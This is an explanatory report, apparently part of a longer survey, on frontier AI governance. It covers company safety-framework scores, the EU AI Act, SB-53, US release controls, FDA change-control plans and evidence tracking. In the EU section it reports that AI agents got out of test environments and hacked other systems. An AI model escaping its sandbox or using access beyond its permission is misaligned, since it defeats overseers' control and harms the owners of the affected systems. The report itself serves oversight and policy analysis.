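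### How specific the promises are

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the AI company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, so some of the measures missing from low-scoring frameworks are already in use at other companies.

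Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most referred to "severe" harm or "acceptable" risk without defining these terms measurably. The overseer in the code-merging example can judge a 0.5% failure rate because the threshold is a number, 1%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who could veto a release. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

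These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, so a firm with careful staff and a vague policy would score badly. The benchmark is demanding for a young field, and one of its designers helped do the rating. The rating also predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy. But the finding about vague promises fits what happened with versions 5.1 and 5.2, where even a sympathetic reader couldn't tell which result would have changed the decision.

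Companies also change their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. If a company doesn't record its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic's August report lists its changes, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. Publishing changes is better than making them silently, but the company still sets the thresholds that its own models have to stay below.

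In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) trace part of the difficulty to the first step of standard risk management, which is defining what a system is for, where its boundaries are and how much risk is acceptable. This is hard for a general-purpose model because it has no short list of uses, and what it can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software around it. They also find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

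Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems into those where scientists disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it. The distinction matters for a regulator, who can already require a developer to name the person with a veto but can't require a reliable test for hidden aims until someone invents one. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions.

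### What the law requires before and after release

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice. Under the code, they give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a Model Report. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It also covers the tests, the safeguards and any outside evaluation. Developers have to keep the report up to date after release and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

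The developer decides whether to release a model and doesn't need the AI Office's approval, but the regulator can reverse that decision afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within weeks. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If so, the Act would not apply to testing that developers use to gather their evidence.

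California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use, and to publish a report when they release a new model. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The rule may also encourage vague frameworks, because it is hard to show that a company broke a promise that wasn't specific.

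The US has no federal licensing law for AI models, but the government has restricted some releases. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The government can therefore block a release, but it has published no threshold for when it will do so. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the arrangement, according to The Information.

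Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. An audit could still be valuable if the auditors can see the evidence that a company redacts for the public. Its influence on a release would then depend on whether the auditors can stop the release or only comment on it.

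### Changes approved in advance

AI companies release new versions every few months, too often for a long outside review of each. Regulators of medical software have a similar problem, because a manufacturer may want to retrain a program whenever new patient data arrive. Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve certain future changes when it first approves a device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan and can later make the changes it describes without a new application.

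According to the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, which it finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, which covers the data, the retraining, the test methods with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, of how the changes may affect one another, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

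Suppose a company sells software that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, and its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners. An update passes if the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of pneumonia cases it detects is at least 90%. In a test on 500 new patients with pneumonia, the retrained version finds 465, or 93%. The lower bound is about 91%, so the company may release the update. If the software had found 455, the estimate would be 91%, still above 90%, but the lower bound would be about 89%, so the company would have to record the failure and keep the old version in use.

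The company can't use the plan to make the software detect tumours as well, because that would change what the device is for. For any other change outside the plan, the company has to work out whether it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, the company needs to submit a new application before it releases the update. Changing the plan itself, for instance to lower the pass mark, generally requires a new application too. A company that makes such a change without approval is selling the device illegally.

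The pass mark still applies to an average over patients, and the plan can't protect someone whose scan is unlike those in the test. But the mark is agreed with an outside regulator before anyone knows the score, and failing to meet it can stop an update. No developer's framework for the most capable models has an equivalent. Anthropic set its 0.80 mark for virology in advance, but it chose the mark itself, and a score above it changed nothing.

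Such a plan would be hard to write for a general-purpose model, because the FDA's method depends on a stated use and an agreed measure of success. A plan for the code-merging agent is more realistic. It could allow a new model version if the rate of bad merges on fresh test changes stays below a fixed bound, and require a new decision if the agent gains access to payments.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a way to track which evidence remains valid after a change. Each piece of evidence carries the exact configuration it came from, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. Suppose an agent issues refunds and a separate server rejects any above a limit. A new model version would invalidate the tests of how well the agent chooses refunds, but a test of the server's limit would remain valid as long as the server stayed the same. The method never counts anything unresolved as safe.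 Srivastava has not tested whether the method improves decisions, and it works only if someone lists the dependencies correctly. For example, if the agent has permission to edit the server's settings, a new model version could also invalidate the test of the limit.
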